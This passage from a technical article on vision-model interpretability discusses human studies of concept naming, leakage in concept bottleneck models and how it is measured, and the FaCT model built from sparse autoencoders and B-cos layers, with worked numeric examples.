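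Even with matching formulas, there's no strong reason to expect agreement, because images can look alike without suggesting a name, or share a simple name while looking nothing alike.

### A small survey of the naming score

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their language model with people. Participants saw images with a feature's strength marked on each cell, wrote down the concept, and predicted the strengths in new images. The correlation between the model's scores and the participants' scores was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

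The interval is wide because the correlation covers only 14 images, from two features. The researchers excluded six other images where the feature was inactive. They also excluded 5 of the 21 participants, whose descriptions were missing or very unspecific. Both features, "branches" and "water", were easy to name. So the result suggests that the model and people find the same *images* hard, but it doesn't show whether they would rank features in the same order.

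The model did better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water, so a feature with a high automated score may still be hard for a person to use.

### Rating an explanation and predicting a model

Human studies differ in what they ask people to do, and this limits what a good result can show:

| Task | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
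|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a name fits the top images | the name is plausible for the strongest cases | weaker activations, and images where the named thing appears but the feature is off |
| Predict a feature's value on new images | people understand when the feature fires | whether the head uses it |
| Predict the model's output | people can anticipate the model | whether the explanation helped, unless a control group went without |
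| Pick the correct prediction from several | the explanation helps people catch errors | whether the explanation is faithful |

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed how far ratings and performance can diverge. Its studies tested two heatmap methods and two prototype models, ProtoPNet and the similar ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 people. Class names were hidden so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. When people saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for *wrong* predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct one of four explained predictions, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

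These results count against using such explanations to catch errors, but they don't show that the explanations were unfaithful. If a model confuses two birds because their wings look alike, a faithful explanation will point to the wing, and people may well find it convincing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the design for requiring fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hiding activation values that prototype models use.

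In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly. Across three realistic scenarios, 1,150 participants studied a model's predictions together with heatmaps, then had to predict its output on new images without heatmaps. The usefulness of each explanation method varied widely between scenarios, so a method that helps people understand one model may not help them with another.

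In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied the same idea to single units instead of whole models. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe it, raters looked at the images that activate a unit most and least, then predicted whether a new image would activate it strongly. The raters were given no names for the units, so the study measured whether the units were understandable, not whether they had been described well. The paper's main finding is its title, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*. The 2025 crowd study and Chiaburu and colleagues' survey continue this work but include names.

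HIVE and Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps and prototypes, not concepts. For concepts, the nearest equivalent is the zebra-prediction study by Schrouff and colleagues.

### Understandable features and used features

None of the single-feature tests involve the head, so a person can understand a feature perfectly even if the model barely uses it, as with the eight aircraft features.

A name can also describe the images that activate a feature without describing how the feature affects the model's output. Pach and colleagues increased the activation of a golden retriever feature in an SAE attached to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and found that this could make the answers mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the language part of LLaVA may not distinguish breeds finely enough. "Dog" therefore describes the feature's effect better than "golden retriever" does. An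 analyst who plans to explain predictions needs to check both which images activate a feature and how it changes the output.

A model may also use a feature that raters cannot name. Sometimes the raters lack the expertise. Crowd workers, for example, may have no word for a marking that a bird specialist would recognise at once, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend expert raters for specialised subjects. Other features may not match any human concept.

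Leaving such features out makes an explanation easier to read but less faithful. A simple remedy is to report how much of the prediction the named features account for. If $c_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the logit and $N$ is the set of features whose names passed a prediction test, then

$$\text{named share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in N}|c_j|}{\sum_j |c_j|}.$$

Suppose stripes contribute 3 to a zebra logit, the mane contributes 1, and two unnamed features contribute 3 and 1. The named share is $4/8$, or 50%. An explanation that listed only stripes and mane would seem complete but omit half of the features' total contribution. A better explanation would also list the unnamed features by number, with their contributions and some of the images that activate them.

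## Test models that predict through their concepts

All the tests so far apply to trained models that were not designed around concepts. The alternative is to build a model whose predictions must pass through concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from that list alone. It still has the form $f(x)=g(h(x))$, but the encoder $h$ now outputs one number $\hat c_j$ per concept, and training pushes each number towards a human label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on knee X-rays, graded for arthritis through 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on the CUB birds, identified through 112 attributes. They trained the models in three ways:

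- Independent: the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head learns to predict the class from the *true* concept labels.
- Sequential: the encoder learns in the same way, but the head learns from the encoder's predictions.
- Joint: both learn together, minimising the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

On birds, independent and sequential models misidentified the species about 24% of the time and joint models 20%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

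The design guarantees that two images with the same concept values get the same prediction. Unlike with a dictionary, there is no reconstruction error that can carry extra information to the head. But the design doesn't guarantee that each value measures the concept it is named after.

### How a "yellow wing" unit can identify a beak

Leakage means that a concept unit carries information about the class beyond the concept itself. Suppose species A and B both have yellow wings and differ only in their beaks, which aren't on the concept list.

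| Species | Share of images | True value of "yellow wing" | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 25% | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the unit always gets wing colour right. A head that received the true concept would have to guess between A and B, so it would classify 75% of the images correctly, but a head that receives the unit's output can separate A from B at 0.85 and classify them all correctly. The explanation would then attribute the decision to the wing when it depended on the beak.

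Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of this on the X-ray task. They trained models with a single concept and compared them with a head that received the concept's true value. Across the ten concepts, the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while the heads with the true values had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. An estimate of a concept shouldn't be more useful than its true value, so the units must have carried information beyond the concept. Independent and sequential models had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

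But separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always no. A head that received only the two predicted probabilities still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it carries some information about the digit's general shape.

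### Correct a concept by hand

Correcting a unit by hand directly tests whether the head uses it as its name suggests. Someone replaces the unit's output with the concept's true value, and the head predicts again. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray models, correcting just two concepts typically reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a small $\lambda$, which put little weight on the concepts, correcting them slightly increased the error.

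In the bird example, if someone confirms that a bird of species B has yellow wings, the unit's value rises from 0.75 to 1. That is above 0.85, so this true statement makes the head wrongly predict A.

Accuracy alone can't reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that predicted concepts and classes perfectly on images of simple 3D shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, one model did as well as a head trained on true values, but the other fell 67 percentage points short.

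Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance after correction always indicates leakage, and that good performance doesn't rule it out. The first claim is probably too strong. A head trained only on concept values between 0.1 and 0.95 may predict poorly when given a 1, even without leakage, and Koh and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to explain why independent models benefit most from full correction. The second claim matters for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a number. Their training includes corrected concepts, so they can perform well after correction even if the vectors carry a lot of other information.

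### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the unit and the true concept each reveal about the class $y$. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $j$ is

$$\text{CTL}_j=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_j;y)-I(c_j;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the concept value reduces it. In the bird example, the uncertainty is 1.5 bits. The true wing colour removes 1 bit and the unit's output removes all 1.5, so the score is $0.5/1.5=0.33$. A companion score, interconcept leakage, shows whether two units carry more information about each other than the true concepts do.

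Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

A low CTL doesn't show that a unit is correctly named. A unit that fired only for species A would remove 0.81 bits of uncertainty, less than the true wing colour does, so its CTL would be zero even though it misses every bird of species B. CTL also misses information that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models give the head direct access to other information about the image. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model ECBM had a CTL of 0.002,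 compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

### Round the concepts to yes or no

One remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, as *hard* models do. *Soft* models pass on the exact values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to limit the information that reaches the head. In the bird example, rounding would turn both A and B into 1, and accuracy would fall to 75%.

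*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft models and found almost no leakage in the hard ones. On CUB, all six identified 70–74% of the birds correctly. But on PartImageNet, which has only 40 part labels for 158 classes, the hard models scored 9–10% and the soft models 71–75%.

A model that received the true part labels would get only about 12% right, so roughly 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must come from information that the true concepts don't contain. This much leaks even though the models predict the concepts with 98–99% accuracy, whereas Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage.

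Rounding doesn't make the concept predictions match their names either. On SUB's generated images of birds with untypical attributes, hard models detected 31–34% of the new attributes and soft models detected 28–33%.

Alshami and colleagues also measure how much of a concept's heatmap falls on the labelled part. For a standard bottleneck model on CUB, the share was 28% with the Grad-CAM heatmap method and 65% with Guided Grad-CAM. This share is one of three terms in their "intervention risk" score, alongside leakage and how uniquely each concept matches one unit. Switching heatmap methods can therefore change the risk score by 0.37 even when the model stays the same.

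### Keep or remove the top concepts

A bottleneck with thousands of concepts may be large enough for a linear head to recover the original classifier even from random units, much as a linear map can restore activations from enough random vectors. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by replacing the linear head. Its model turns CLIP's image and text activations into two lists of concept scores, sets negative scores to zero, and multiplies the lists together concept by concept. The score for a class name is essentially the sum of its five largest products.

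They tested sufficiency by keeping only the top concepts and necessity by removing them. As a control, they kept or removed the same number of concepts chosen at random from those that contributed positively. The model's normal accuracy on ImageNet is 81.7%.

| Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
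| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

On CUB, where normal accuracy is 76.5%, keeping only the top three concepts gave 72.6% and removing them gave 7.6%. The random control is demanding because only about ten concepts usually contribute to a prediction.

These results confirm that the model relies on few concepts, but much of the pattern follows from how the model calculates its scores. The score for a class uses only five products, so keeping the top five for the predicted class leaves its score intact, apart from any rescaling, and can't raise the score of a rival. The full recovery at five is therefore close to guaranteed. The results also don't show that the concepts match their names, since a species detector named "striped wing" would pass the same test.

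Shi and colleagues also simulated hand corrections, using labels from an object detector. Moderately raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. On CUB, this fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong. When they shuffled the labels among the units, accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB, so the match between labels and units matters.

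The labels may also have contained information about the image's true class. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts on that class's list. If the test labels came from the same procedure, raising the labelled concepts favours the right class even where a unit's name is wrong, and shuffling the labels doesn't control for this. In a separate check on ImageNet, removing the concepts that weren't on the true class's list raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%.

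A stricter correction replaced all the concept scores with the detector's yes-or-no labels, and accuracy fell to 49.4% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CUB. Shi and colleagues attribute this to missing labels and to losing information about how strong each score was. The second cause implies that the model's predictions depend on more than which concepts are present.

They also had GPT-4o check the names of 60 CUB concepts. The named concept was present in 67% of the images that activated a unit most, compared with 31% of random images.

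### FaCT: put the sparse autoencoder inside the model

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a bottleneck without choosing the concepts in advance. It inserts an SAE into an image classifier, so the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. The rest of the classifier consists of B-cos layers, which make it possible to write each class score as an exact sum of the concepts' contributions.

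An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds a constant called a bias, and sets negative results to zero. A B-cos layer has no bias. With a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and an input $z$, one of its units outputs

$$|\cos(w,z)|^{B-1}\,(w\cdot z).$$

For $B>1$, the cosine factor shrinks the output unless the input points along $w$. For a given input, this factor is a number, so the layer multiplies $z$ by a matrix that depends on $z$. A stack of such layers does the same, because a product of matrices is also a matrix.

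This gives the first sum. The SAE turns the activations $a$ into feature values $u_j$ and passes on $\hat a=\sum_j u_jv_j$. The later layers are B-cos layers, so they multiply $\hat a$ by a vector $m_c$ to produce the logit for class $c$:

$$g_c(\hat a)=m_c\cdot\hat a=\sum_j \underbrace{u_j\,(m_c\cdot v_j)}_{\text{contribution of concept }j}.$$

If the layer has many locations, the analyst sums each concept's contributions over them. The formula resembles the one for a linear head, but $m_c$ changes from image to image and there is no term for reconstruction error.

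The second sum traces a concept back to the pixels. The layers before the SAE are also B-cos layers, so $a=M(x)\,x$ for some matrix $M(x)$. Let $e_j$ be the encoder weights of feature $j$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. Then

$$u_j=s_j\,(e_j\cdot a)=\sum_i \underbrace{s_j\,\big[M(x)^\top e_j\big]_i\,x_i}_{\text{contribution of pixel value }i}.$$

The SAE's encoder has no bias, because a bias would add a constant to $u_j$ that could not be attributed to any pixel. Its decoder has none either, because a bias there would add an amount to the logit that could not be attributed to any concept.

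### What the sums cost and how well the concepts score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added TopK SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 features to three B-cos networks: two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. At every layer tested, adding the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 points.

In deletion tests on images from 50 classes, removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of gradient or Sobol index, especially in earlier layers. But neither alternative is a strong baseline here. The plain gradient ignores how active each concept is, so gradient × input would have been a fairer comparison. Sobol indices need many runs of the model, and with so many features the researchers could run only 4 sampling rounds per image, compared with 32 in CRAFT.

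Part of the steep drop in early layers came from a few "always-on" concepts, which are active in every image and may represent something like the average activation. When the researchers exempted these from deletion, the steep drop disappeared, but ranking by contribution still did best.

They also introduced a consistency score, the C²-score. For each image that activates a concept, they average DINOv2's activations over the pixels, weighted by how much each pixel contributed to the concept. They call the result $E_j(x)$. The score is

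$$\sum_{x\neq x'} S_j(x)\,S_j(x')\cos\big(E_j(x),E_j(x')\big)\;-\;\text{the same sum for random pixel maps},$$

where $S_j(x)$ is the concept's share of its total activation that falls on image $x$. Unlike the monosemanticity score, this compares the parts of the images that drove the concept, not whole images.

In the last block of a ResNet-50, the average was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels. An untrained SAE in the same network would be a useful control.

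In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts from 1 to 5, based on ten images per concept. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the network's own channels. Adding the pixel maps raised ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points on average, but the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts selected for low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them, even without the maps, so the maps may not account for the whole increase. Like other ratings, these mainly show that the concepts are plausible.

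### What the exact sums leave open

FaCT's sums are exact for the new model, but they don't explain the network it came from. The SAE changes the activations that later layers receive, so the two models may use different evidence even if their accuracy is similar. FaCT's explanation therefore can't substitute for an explanation of a classifier already in use, but this problem doesn't arise if FaCT itself is deployed.

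The sums don't show that a concept's name is right either. In one example, FaCT classified a picture of basketball as volleyball. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call one of the contributing concepts "limbs", while the best of CLIP-Dissect's top three names for it was "flexible". The concept contributes the same amount under either name. The later layers also receive each concept's exact strength, as in a soft bottleneck model, so they can use differences that the name doesn't describe.

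A concept's contribution also differs from the effect of removing the concept. For example, a single B-cos unit with $B=2$ and $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ might take the strengths of two concepts as inputs, 3 for stripes and 4 for mane. The input points along $w$, so the cosine is 1 and the output is $1.8+3.2=5$.

| Concept | Contribution | Output without it | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1.8 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
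| Mane | 3.2 | 1.08 | 3.92 |

The contributions add up to 5, but the drops add up to 6.36, because removing either concept also turns the input away from $w$, which shrinks the other concept's contribution. In other networks, the drops can add up to less than the contributions, for example when one concept can replace another.

Several ways of dividing credit among concepts can add up exactly to the same output. If an output of 12 is the product of two concepts with strengths 3 and 4, the first concept could get all 12, the second could get all 12, or each could get 6. The design of B-cos layers fixes one division. To find out what would happen without a concept, an analyst still has to remove it and run the model again.
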